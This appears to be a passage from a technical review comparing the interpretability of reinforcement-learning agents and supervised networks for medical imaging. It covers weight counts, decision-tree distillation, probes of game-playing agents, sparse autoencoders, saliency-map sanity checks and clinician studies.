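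A more basic difference is that the landmark agent's final position is the sum of its moves, while a vision-language model writes its answer in a separate step. The original image is usually still available at that step, so the model could answer without using any of the crops it requested. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) argues that zooming in by general-purpose models shows which region an answer depends on only if the model uses that region. The paper cites studies in which most of the gains from training with zoom tools came from the model's own abilities, not from the crops. It is similarly uncertain whether the answer depends on the reasoning that such models write out.

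Researchers can test this by changing the images the model receives. In *VisualNeedle* (2026), a benchmark of small details in crowded, non-medical images, GPT-5.4 answered 31.2% of questions correctly with its normal crops. When the researchers secretly replaced the crops with black images, accuracy fell to 8.3%, so the model was using the crops. With crops of randomly chosen regions, accuracy was 23.7%, so much of the benefit did not depend on which regions the model selected, perhaps because some of the random crops included the right detail.

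Cheng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Immediate and Prospective Credit Assignment*, applied a similar test to medical imaging. Their model answers multiple-choice questions about medical images and can zoom in before answering. During training, the program compared each region the model zoomed in on with random patches of the same size from the same image. It gave extra credit for a zoom if the chosen region made the correct answer more likely or led to a better next step.

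They then checked whether the content of a crop affected where the trained model looked next. They took 100 points at which it had just zoomed in and had it propose next steps, sometimes after the real crop and sometimes after a random patch. A separate model answered the questions using the resulting images. It was right 2.75 percentage points more often when the proposals had followed the real crop (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 5.10). But the trained model might have used the coordinates and reasoning that accompanied the crop to choose where to look. When the researchers removed these and allowed new crops only from the original images, the advantage was 2.13 points (95% confidence interval −0.22 to 4.48). The content of a crop probably does influence the model's next choice, but the effect looks small and could be zero.

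The option to zoom made a clearer difference to the answers. On new questions from the two collections used in training, the larger version of the model scored 75.1% with the tool and 67.2% without it. Cheng and colleagues point out that a change after a zoom may come from the text the request adds to the model's input rather than from the new pixels. Some zooms also seem to have been unnecessary, because a version that spread the extra credit over everything the model wrote, not just the zoom requests, zoomed in about a third more often with no measurable difference in accuracy.

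Many answers have no path to inspect. The trained model averaged 0.43 crops per question on those two collections, so it must have answered at least 57% of the questions without zooming in.

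## The neural network inside the agent

An action trace can list the Q-values behind every move, but finding out how the network computed them requires studying the network itself. Stember and Shalu saw millions of unreadable weights as a weakness of supervised learning, but their own agents contain networks of the same kind.

### Counting the weights

The gaze-point study describes its network in enough detail for a reader to count the weights. The slice passes through four convolutional layers, each with 32 filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, here 3 pixels wide and 3 high, that slides across the layer's input to produce one new image. The convolutional layers are followed by a layer of 512 units and then the output layer. Only the output layer differs between the two networks, with three units for the agent and two for the supervised network.

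The preprint doesn't give the size of the input. The count below assumes a full BraTS slice of 240 × 240 pixels with three colour channels, since the gaze points were red and the agent's marker was blue. It also assumes that each convolution halves the width and height of the image, so the image is 15 × 15 pixels after the fourth. The numbers added at the end of each calculation are constants that the network also learns.

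| Layer | Calculation | Agent | Supervised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 3 × 3 × 3 × 32 + 32 | 896 | 896 |
| Three further convolutions | 3 × (3 × 3 × 32 × 32 + 32) | 27,744 | 27,744 |
| 512 units | 15 × 15 × 32 × 512 + 512 | 3,686,912 | 3,686,912 |
| Output | 512 × 3 + 3, or 512 × 2 + 2 | 1,539 | 1,026 |
| Total | | 3,717,091 | 3,716,578 |

The agent's network has 513 more weights than the supervised one. More than 99% of the weights in each are in the 512-unit layer.

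The description of the layer sizes is ambiguous. Stember and Shalu moved the filters two pixels at a time, which normally halves the image, but they also wrote that they added padding to "maintain the size" of the result. If the image stayed at 240 × 240 throughout, each network would have about 944 million weights. The smaller count, which assumes halving, is more plausible for an agent that took seven and a half minutes to train. Either way, the two networks differ by 513 weights.

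Premise 2 of their argument, that nobody can read a supervised network's weights, therefore applies equally to the agent. The agent's final position may even be harder to explain, because it depends on many runs of the network. On the tumour board, the agent's network runs 20 times per slice, while a supervised network runs once. But each run only selects one of three moves, which may be easier to study than a pair of coordinates.

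### Why an agent may be harder to understand

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that interpretability is generally harder to achieve in RL than in supervised learning, partly because actions have long-term consequences. To understand why one first move on the tumour board has a higher Q-value than another, a person has to work out what the agent would do afterwards.

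States and actions also depend on each other. A wrong move can take the agent to a part of the scan that it seldom visited in training, where its next choice may be even worse. Someone investigating a supervised network can review the labelled images it was trained on, but an agent also learns from its own past moves, many of them chosen by earlier versions of its network. In the gaze-point study, the program began deleting the oldest moves once it had stored 12,000.

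Rudin and colleagues conclude that the policies of deep RL agents are typically "essentially impossible to understand or trust". They base this conclusion on argument, not experiment, and it fits some tasks better than others. A landmark agent's best move is usually the one with the highest immediate reward. Stember and Shalu's classification agent gives only one answer per test slice, so it has no later moves to consider. The argument fits Rudin and colleagues' own example much better, an agent that sets insulin doses for people with type 1 diabetes, because each dose changes the blood sugar level the agent must respond to next. Rewards are most useful for sequences of decisions like these, which are also the hardest to interpret.

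Some specialists in medical RL also regard its systems as opaque. Elmekki, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive review of reinforcement learning for medical ultrasound imaging*, are enthusiastic about RL but write that its systems often function as "black boxes", the same complaint that Stember and Shalu make about supervised networks. They think this makes errors harder to detect and regulatory approval harder to obtain. Their suggested remedies include saliency maps and other tools that researchers also use on supervised networks. They also recommend simpler rewards tied to measurable clinical improvements, so they agree that reward design can help, but they don't think using rewards is enough to make a system transparent.

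### Policies that a person can read

An RL policy doesn't have to be a neural network. Saulières lists 54 works on policies with a readable form, including ten on decision trees and three on programs. Another 34 works train a readable copy of an opaque policy, and the copy is a decision tree in half of these.

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. Rudin and colleagues show one for cart-pole, a game in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole balanced. The tree uses measurements such as the pole's angle and how fast it is tipping. A plot of the tree's decisions shows that the policy treats left and right differently, although the game is symmetrical. A reader could not have seen this asymmetry from the reward for keeping the pole up.

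Good trees are difficult to train directly with rewards. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, instead distilled them from trained neural networks, meaning that they taught each tree to copy a network. With a DQN as the teacher, the method works like this:

1. The DQN plays some games, and a program records every state along with the action the DQN chose.
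2. The program draws a sample of these records, favouring states where a wrong action would be costly, and fits a tree that predicts the action from the state.
3. The tree plays the next games. It makes mistakes that the DQN would not make and so reaches new states. The program records what the DQN would have done in each of them.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 with the enlarged collection and finally keeps the best tree.

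In step 2, the program measures how serious a wrong action would be by the gap between the largest and smallest Q-values. In the landmark agent's five-step trace, the Q-values at the first position run from 2.1 to 2.7, a gap of 0.6. At the fourth position they run from 0.7 to 1.0, a gap of 0.3, so the program would be half as likely to draw that record as the first. Q-values give RL a practical advantage here because they can make the tree smaller. For perfect play in the video game Pong, Bastani and colleagues needed a tree with 769 nodes (questions and final actions combined), compared with 7,967 using a method that ignored the Q-values.

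The trees scored almost as well as the networks they copied:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Network's score | Tree's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,189 | 4,014 |

The scores in the first three rows are the highest possible, and the robot's score fell by about 4%. Very small trees can lose much more. In *MountainCar*, another standard test, the neural network in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) scored −63.2, and the best of several small trees scored −105.3. Scores closer to zero are better in this test.

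A tree can match a network's score and still behave differently. In simplified Pong, a checking program found that if the ball started near the edge of the screen, the tree could move the paddle back and forth and miss the ball. The original network did not make this mistake. Anyone using the tree to explain the network would have wrongly attributed the fault to the network, which is the danger Rudin saw in explaining black boxes with simpler models.

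But the tree was much easier to check. Bastani and colleagues added a question at the top to correct the fault, and then proved that the repaired tree never loses, but they could not rule out other faults in the network. A distilled tree is therefore more useful as a replacement for a network than as an explanation of it. Even then, few people could take in all 769 nodes of the Pong tree, though a reader could follow a single decision through it.

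None of these trees worked directly from images. The Pong tree used quantities such as the ball's position and velocity, which were extracted from the screen beforehand. A brain slice has 57,600 pixels, and a question such as "is pixel (112, 87) brighter than 140?" has no anatomical meaning, because the answer could change if the patient's head moved by a few millimetres.

A developer would first need a program that turned the scan into meaningful quantities, such as the position of the tumour. The policy for the tumour board would then only have to move right if the tumour lies to the right, move down if it lies below, and otherwise stay. But the difficult part would be finding the tumour, and a supervised network would probably do that. Barata and colleagues' skin cancer agent already relies on a supervised network in this way, so a tree that copied the agent would leave that network unexplained.

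When Rudin and colleagues wrote their review, supervised learning had a wider choice of interpretable designs for images than deep RL did. They cite several supervised networks that are partly interpretable and as accurate as ordinary ones, including some that compare an image with stored examples. They knew of no general method for deep RL that was both interpretable and good at its task.

### Features inside game-playing agents

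Researchers can also leave the network as it is and try to work out what its parts do. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) had already done this for an agent trained on CoinRun, the game in which Langosco and colleagues' agent learned to run right. It found features, or patterns of activity in one layer of the network, that responded to coins, enemies and buzzsaws. The researchers labelled each feature by looking at the screens that activated it most, and calculated how much it raised or lowered the agent's predicted chance of success.

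The researchers tested the labels by editing the network. When they removed the buzzsaw feature, the agent failed by hitting a buzzsaw in 12.76% of levels, up from 0.37%, while other failures hardly changed. When they left the network alone and made the buzzsaws invisible, the agent hit them in 32.20% of levels. The feature therefore affected the agent's behaviour, but the network had other ways to detect buzzsaws.

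Finding a coin feature does not prove that an agent pursues coins. Every level ended with both a coin and a long wall, and Hilton and colleagues point out that a network could split the credit between the two in different ways and still make nearly the same predictions.

The number of training levels made a large difference. Two researchers judged whether the features of agents trained on different numbers of levels made sense:

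| Training levels | Features judged interpretable | Unseen levels completed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 97% |
| 100,000 | 84% | 99% |

These are averages over two agents at each size and, for the features, over both judges. The judgements were subjective, and the judges could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on. Hilton and colleagues suggest that readable features tend to form when the training data are varied enough, though they call this "highly unproven". If it holds for scans, a network trained on as few images as Stember and Shalu's might have no readable features.

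Hilton and colleagues also compared their agent with a supervised network. They used a method that starts from random noise and changes the image until it strongly activates a chosen part of the network. For a network trained to classify photographs, this produces recognisable patterns. For the CoinRun agent, it produced only clouds of colour beyond the first layer, whatever adjustments they tried. They think this is because the game requires little visual ability, since a few pixels are enough to identify an object. A supervised network trained on such simple images might be just as hard to visualise, so the result isn't good evidence that training with rewards makes a network harder to interpret.

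In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found plans inside agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained simple formulas, called linear probes, to predict an agent's future moves from the numbers inside its network. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, the predictions usually traced connected routes from the boxes to the targets. An action trace would record such a route only as the agent followed it, and would omit routes the agent had considered and dropped.

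To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then changed the numbers inside the network to represent a plan to take the long route. When they changed the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% after random changes of similar size. In levels with two routes for a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. Changing the first layer was less effective for boxes, at 56.2% compared with 31.5% for random changes.

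Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further with an agent of the same design. Its network has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid out like the board. The researchers inspected each channel and could label all but 21. They assigned 59, the path channels, to the planned paths of the player and the boxes. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing the stored values of 37 randomly chosen path channels, a fairer comparison because the groups are the same size, lowered it by 41.3%.

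They also worked out how the network extends a path square by square, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Using this knowledge, they strengthened the relevant weights by a factor of 1.4, and the agent solved a puzzle on a 40 × 40 board although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. They found the same kinds of structure in four other separately trained networks.

This is a much fuller account than the reward or the action trace could give. Producing it also took a lot of work, even for a game with exact rules and a network whose layout matches the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in one other game and one other type of network, but left open whether agents in general learn to plan.

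### Features inside medical imaging networks

Researchers have recently started using sparse autoencoders to interpret medical networks. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express the first network's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a long list. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to one concept, such as a pacemaker or fluid around the lungs.

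In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) applied the method to MAIRA-2, a model that writes the findings section of chest X-ray reports. Its developers trained it on existing scans and reports, without rewards. The autoencoder had 16,384 features, of which about 256 were active at a time. A language model wrote a description of each feature from 50 examples. The researchers then tested whether a language model could use each description to predict when the feature would be active in other examples.

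Only 288 features, or 1.8%, scored above 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, and 46% scored below 0.5. Some of the best descriptions were clinically specific, such as the placement or removal of a chest tube (0.96) and a twisted or calcified aorta (0.89), but another high-scoring description referred to the use of the word "however" (0.93).

The remaining features may still be meaningful despite their low scores. The researchers doubted that the language model could read X-rays reliably and gave it only text, so it may have missed features that a radiologist would recognise in the images. Bouzid and colleagues also strengthened or weakened individual features to see whether the reports changed as expected. Sometimes only the intended finding changed, but in other cases unrelated parts of the report changed or nothing happened.

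Two studies of networks that represent medical images without writing reports had more encouraging results. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) found that ten features were enough to recover 87.8% of a network's performance on later tasks. A language model judged whether the features matched single concepts. *MedSAE* (2025) reports "approximately" single-concept features in MedCLIP, a model that links chest X-rays with text. But two of its highest-scoring features are named "Normal chest X-ray with clear visualization of lungs, heart, and rib cage" and "Normal adult chest radiograph", which a radiologist would find hard to tell apart. Using these names to predict when the features were active gave accuracies of 0.72 and 0.70.

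Neither agents nor networks trained without rewards have proved easier to analyse. The Sokoban agents are the best understood of the networks described here, so networks trained with rewards can be explained in detail. But Sokoban is by far the simplest task. Researchers can list every possible move and check a predicted plan against what the agent does next, while nobody has a complete list of what a network might respond to in a chest X-ray. MAIRA-2 is also much larger than the Sokoban agents, with a language component of 7 billion weights. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most successful explanations of this kind concern narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and that agents built on language models bring further difficulties.

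A useful comparison would apply the same interpretability methods to a reward-trained network and a supervised network with the same design and training images. Stember and Shalu's gaze-point networks are nearly such a pair, but the supervised one was so inaccurate that it may have learned few tumour features to compare.

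## Heatmaps and intervention tests

Researchers can find out which parts of an image affect a network's output without first working out what its internal features mean. They can compute a saliency map, or change the image and run the network again. Both methods work on any network that turns an image into numbers, including supervised networks and agents. For a supervised classifier, the output studied is usually the score of one diagnosis, while for a DQN it is the Q-value of one action at one step.

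### Two ways to make a heatmap

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a method that starts from the network's last convolutional layer. The output of this layer is a stack of small images called feature maps. The method first gives each feature map a weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative values to zero:

heatmap(i, j) = max(0, Σ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

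- y is the output to explain, such as the score for "tumour".
- Aₖ(i, j) is the number in row i and column j of feature map k.
- ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) is how fast y rises as that number rises.
- Z is the number of cells in a feature map, so αₖ is an average over all of them.
- The first sum runs over the cells of one feature map, the second over the feature maps.

Suppose a network has two feature maps, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. At a cell over the tumour, the maps' values are 3 and 0, so the weighted sum is 1.5 and the heatmap is bright there. At a cell over the skull, the values are 1 and 4. The weighted sum is −0.3, which the method replaces with 0, so the heatmap is dark there.

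To use Grad-CAM on a DQN, a researcher sets y to Q(s, a), the Q-value of the action being explained. Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019), in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, similarly used an actor-critic agent's action scores. In the submarine game Seaquest, their agent kept running out of oxygen, and the heatmaps did not highlight the oxygen gauge. They suggested that the agent had never connected the gauge with the end of the game. A direct test would be to change the gauge on the screen and see whether the agent's moves change.

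Grad-CAM's heatmaps are coarse. If the last convolutional layer of Stember and Shalu's gaze-point agent measures 15 × 15, as assumed earlier, each heatmap cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of the slice.

Perturbation saliency measures the effect of hiding part of the image. In its simplest form, called occlusion, a program covers a small patch around a point p and records how far the output falls:

S(p) = Q(s, a) − Q(sₚ, a)

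Here sₚ is the image with the patch covered. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred each area instead of covering it, and counted the change in the scores of all the actions. Applied to Q-values, their formula is

S(p) = ½ Σ [Q(s, a) − Q(sₚ, a)]²

with the sum running over the actions. They tested one point in every five pixels in each direction. On a 240 × 240 slice, that would take 2,304 runs of the network for a single step and about 46,000 for a search of 20 steps. Grad-CAM needs only one run per map, plus part of the backward calculation that training uses.

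### Masking a tumour on the board

An invented example shows how a heatmap can mislead when it explains a Q-value. The agent on the tumour board has 16 steps left, and the tumour fills the block to its right and the one below that. The first row of the table gives approximately correct Q-values for this position. The other rows show invented outputs for when someone covers the tumour, or the ventricles, with pixels that look like ordinary brain tissue.

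| Image | Stay | Down | Right | Average | Right minus average | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.0 | 13.5 | **15.0** | 13.5 | 1.5 | Right |
| Tumour masked | 4.0 | 5.5 | **7.0** | 5.5 | 1.5 | Right |
| Ventricles masked | 12.0 | **14.5** | 14.0 | 13.5 | 0.5 | Down |

The agent still moves right when the tumour is removed, but it moves down when the ventricles are removed. Yet the occlusion formula gives the tumour a score of 8 (15 − 7) and the ventricles a score of 1, and Greydanus and colleagues' formula gives them scores of 96 and 1. Either heatmap would be bright over the tumour and almost dark over the ventricles, so a radiologist would probably conclude, wrongly, that the agent moved right because of the tumour.

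The tumour affects how much reward the network predicts for every action, while the ventricles affect which action has the highest Q-value. *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) separates these effects by subtracting the average Q-value from that of the chosen action, as in the table's sixth column. Masking the tumour does not change this difference, and masking the ventricles lowers it by 1. In the paper's experiments, the heatmap methods that best identified what mattered for the predicted reward were often not the best at identifying what mattered for the choice of action.

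A supervised classifier can have a similar problem if one region raises the scores of all diagnoses. But its scores do not include a forecast of future reward, which makes up most of a Q-value on the tumour board.

An agent also has more outputs to explain. On the tumour board, three actions and 20 steps give 60 possible heatmaps for one slice, while a supervised network that outputs a pair of coordinates has two. None of the 60 explains the agent's final position, because each covers a single step. To find out whether the tumour determined where the agent stopped, a researcher has to mask the tumour at every step and rerun the search.

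### Reading an agent's heatmap

Heatmaps can expose a shortcut if it occupies its own part of the image. Greydanus and colleagues created such a shortcut by adding a few "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that revealed an expert player's next move. They trained some agents with these hints and others with random pixels in the same place. Both groups learned by copying the expert, so this was supervised training, although the researchers had trained the expert with rewards. They couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the heatmaps of the agents with real hints highlighted the hint pixels.

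The researchers then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. After the plain videos, 11 students picked the agent without the shortcut as the more robust player. After the same videos with heatmaps, 18 did, while eight still preferred the agent with the shortcut. All the students saw the plain videos first, so part of the change may have come from watching the agents twice. In a heatmap of an X-ray, a text marker in the corner would be about as easy to spot as the hint pixels, but a difference in brightness across the whole image would be harder to spot because there is no specific location to highlight.

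Heatmaps also helped the researchers find a gap in a reward. Their agents for the maze game Ms. Pac-Man did not track the ghosts they were supposed to avoid, so the researchers looked at how the game awards points. They noticed that the agent received zero, rather than a penalty, when a ghost caught it. They could have found this beforehand by reading the reward function, but the heatmaps gave them a reason to look.

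In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how often researchers test their interpretations of agents' heatmaps. They collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour from 11 papers in a set of 90. The researchers who made these claims used a heatmap to explain what an agent had learned in 40 of them, but backed only three with further experiments. One of those experiments consisted of making more heatmaps from other runs of the game.

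Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations in versions of the games where they could move objects. They trained the agents with an actor-critic method and made heatmaps in three ways: blurring areas, masking whole objects, and calculating gradients, the rates of change that Grad-CAM also uses.

Their first test examined a well-known explanation of how agents play Breakout. Once an agent has knocked a tunnel through the bricks, the tunnel often lights up on the heatmap, and observers have concluded that the agent aims for it. If so, the bright area should follow the tunnel when it moves. When the researchers shifted the bricks left, the tunnel dimmed, and when they shifted them right, it brightened. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore the original pattern. The brightness depended heavily on the tunnel's position, so it was poor evidence that the agent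 recognised tunnels in general.

The second test used Amidar, a game in which the player covers a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The score displayed on the screen was often as bright on the heatmaps as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used it as a guide to where it was in the game. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed number in four ways and followed the agent for the first 1,000 steps, averaging over 50 samples. All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, typically because it died early, so the display did influence its behaviour. But the brightness of the score hardly changed. For the object-masking heatmaps, the correlations between the change in reward and the change in brightness were:

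| Displayed score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Reset to zero every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 |
| Replaced by a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 |
| Counting down from 3,000 | 0.119 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 |

Even the strongest of these correlations accounts for less than 8% of the variation. The paper's main text describes all but one as statistically insignificant, but the p-values in its appendix show that only the last one is insignificant. Correcting this mistake does not make the heatmaps any more useful, because very weak correlations can be significant with so many time steps. The correlations were between −0.10 and −0.02 for heatmaps made by blurring, and between 0.26 and 0.29 for the gradient method.

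The third explanation was that the agent watched for nearby enemies, since enemies close to the player seemed brighter. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the object-masking heatmaps showed no consistent relation between distance and brightness. When the researchers moved enemies closer or further away, the correlations for the five enemies were between −0.06 and 0.04. The blurring heatmaps gave the impression a little more support, as nearer enemies were somewhat brighter in ordinary play, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. However, moving the enemies had a significant effect for only one of the five.

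Atrey and colleagues concluded that heatmaps are useful for suggesting explanations, which people then need to test. Huber and colleagues object that such tests don't show whether a heatmap was wrong or people misread an accurate one. The difference matters when choosing a heatmap method, but a radiologist who relied on the explanation would be misled either way.

### Following attention during training

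Later work has made heatmaps more useful by combining them with interventions. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) measured what they call attention, the share of an agent's saliency that fell on each object in a game, averaged over a fixed set of screens. They repeated this measurement throughout training. In Breakout, they compared four training algorithms, with ten agents for each. All the agents had the same network design and reward.

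| Algorithm | Attention on the bricks after training | Score after recolouring the bricks |
|---|---|---|
| DQN and its variant QR-DQN | about 60% | Fell almost to zero |
| A2C and PPO, two actor-critic methods | about 20% | About the same |

The agents mostly ignored the score display and the wall above the bricks, and recolouring these had no measurable effect on any agent. The heatmaps therefore identified a weakness that the game scores did not reveal. Before the recolouring, QR-DQN and both actor-critic methods scored about 400 points, while the plain DQN scored about 200. Three other heatmap methods also showed the two DQN algorithms relying heavily on the bricks.

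The reward was the same for all 40 agents, so nobody could have used it to predict which would fail when the bricks changed colour. Beylier and colleagues trace part of the difference to the DQNs' replay memory, but the algorithms also differed in other training settings, which may have contributed. Stember and Shalu's tumour agents also have a replay memory, but nobody seems to have tested whether they depend on an equally fragile feature of a scan.

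In a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no points, the agents still gave that ball some attention. They also went after it in some of 100 test trials where they could reach only one ball. Someone who knew the reward would have expected them to ignore the second ball.

The researchers also trained simulated arms to press coloured buttons. When the buttons stayed in the same place, the agents relied mainly on the position of the arm. Agents trained with buttons that shifted by 10 cm relied significantly more on the buttons themselves (p = 0.009), but performed much worse. Landmark agents trained on aligned brain scans may similarly learn to rely on position rather than on the landmarks themselves.

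Applying this method to scans would take more preparation. In a game, a program can identify which pixels belong to the ball, but in an MRI scan someone would first have to outline the tumour, the ventricles, the skull and anything else of interest.

### Does the map depend on what the network learned?

A heatmap can look convincing even if it has little to do with the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and made a new heatmap after each replacement. A heatmap that reflects what the network has learned should change a great deal. In the second, they trained a copy of the network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its heatmaps with those of the normal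 network.

Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed. Guided Backpropagation, which produces sharp maps, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their heatmaps barely changed when the researchers randomized every layer, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training. A radiologist shown such a map of a brain scan might see an outlined tumour and assume the network had found it.

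The result depends partly on the images, because almost any heatmap will highlight the object in a picture that contains only one. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the first test on pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed because it highlighted the right object when the network had learned its task and gave a visibly different map when the weights were random.

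Huber and colleagues ran the weight test on DQNs for four Atari games. Heatmaps from Greydanus and colleagues' blurring method depended only weakly on the weights of the output layer, which turns the network's features into Q-values. When Huber and colleagues changed the method's formula to use only the chosen action's Q-value, the heatmaps depended much more on those weights.

They also used an insertion test, which starts from a completely masked screen, uncovers the pixels that the heatmap ranks highest, and measures how quickly the Q-value rises. The outcome depended heavily on how they masked the screen. For Pac-Man, the average scores over 1,000 screens were:

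| Heatmap | Tested on a black screen | Tested on a screen of random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion with grey patches | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random heatmap | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Higher scores are better. Each kind of occlusion did well in one test and worse than a random heatmap in the other, although the scores varied widely from screen to screen. The choice of mask would matter at least as much on a brain scan, where a black patch might resemble fluid or a surgical cavity. The network would then respond to the patch itself as well as to the loss of what it covered.

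Newer heatmap methods can still fail such tests. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, a 2026 study of veterinary photographs, randomized the last block of several supervised networks. This changed the predicted disease in a third to two thirds of the images, but heatmaps from one recent method, LeGrad, still correlated with the originals at more than 0.93. Heatmaps that combined gradients with feature maps, as Grad-CAM does, passed. The study calls even a pass "a weak guarantee", because it does not show that the heatmap falls on a lesion.

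### Does the map fall on the disease?

Medical researchers have usually compared heatmaps with outlines drawn by experts. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) applied a demanding version of this test to two collections of chest X-rays. It compared each heatmap with the output of a network trained to find the disease and with the average of all the expert outlines. The average outline is the same for every patient, so a heatmap that does no better than this gives a doctor no information about where the disease is in a particular patient. The study also measured whether heatmaps changed when the researchers randomized the network's weights, and whether separately trained networks produced similar heatmaps.

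In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists on ten common chest X-ray findings. Ridley reported in *Solving the 'black box'* that all seven located the findings less accurately than the radiologists did. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was widest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes. This is expected because Grad-CAM's maps are coarse, and it is a drawback for small tumours.

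Three-dimensional scans are harder still. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM heatmaps from a supervised 3D network without knowing which system had produced them. Only 37 highlighted a slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core.

Other results support the suspicion that the agent in Stember and Shalu's classification study had neater heatmaps because it was more accurate, not because it was trained with rewards. Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM located disease better when the supervised model was more confident. In 2026, *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* reported a similar relationship for a network that outlines lesions. Across 47 test patients, the share of the heatmap inside the lesion had a correlation of 0.405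 with the accuracy of its outlines.

A heatmap can also miss the disease because the network relied on something else in the image. If a network relies on a hospital's text marker, as some of the supervised chest X-ray networks described earlier did, a faithful heatmap should highlight the marker. Comparing that heatmap with an expert's outline of the disease would count an accurate explanation as a failure. To find out whether the heatmap or the network is at fault, researchers have to remove the marker and see whether the diagnosis changes.

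Agreement with doctors has the same limitation. In *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques*, Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor and colleagues (2023) had two dermatologists compare heatmaps with the asymmetry, irregular borders and mixed colours of 100 melanomas. Grad-CAM agreed fully or partly with their assessments in 93.6% of cases. But the researchers had chosen only melanomas that the network had classified correctly, and another network had already cropped out most of the background, so the heatmaps had few wrong places to highlight. The result shows that the heatmaps were plausible, but it doesn't establish that they faithfully represented how the network classified the images.

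### Do heatmaps help clinicians catch mistakes?

Borra and colleagues write that explanations allow physicians to detect when a model relies on artefacts or on the habits of one institution. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested this claim in a randomized study of 457 hospital clinicians in the United States. The clinicians read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the patients' chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI advice they received came from models the researchers had deliberately biased.

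| Advice | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with heatmaps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 |

Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Heatmaps recovered only about two of the percentage points lost to the biased models, and chance could explain that difference (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Greydanus and colleagues' students did better at spotting the agent with the shortcut, but their task was easier because they compared two agents side by side and were asked which was more robust, whereas the clinicians were trying to diagnose a patient.

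People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to how much it helps them. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, asked 231 people to predict what a simulated self-driving car would do next, before and after seeing an explanation of its policy. Each explanation described the same policy as a decision tree, as a program or in words. Participants found the written descriptions easier to use (p < 0.05), but the decision tree helped them more in predicting the car's actions (p < 0.001). A study that only asked radiologists whether they found an agent understandable could therefore reach the wrong conclusion.

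### A fair comparison

No published study seems to apply these intervention tests to an agent that moves over a medical scan, or to compare such an agent with an equally accurate supervised network on interpretability. In the closest experiment, Cheng and colleagues took the regions that a medical vision-language model had zoomed in on and replaced them with random patches.

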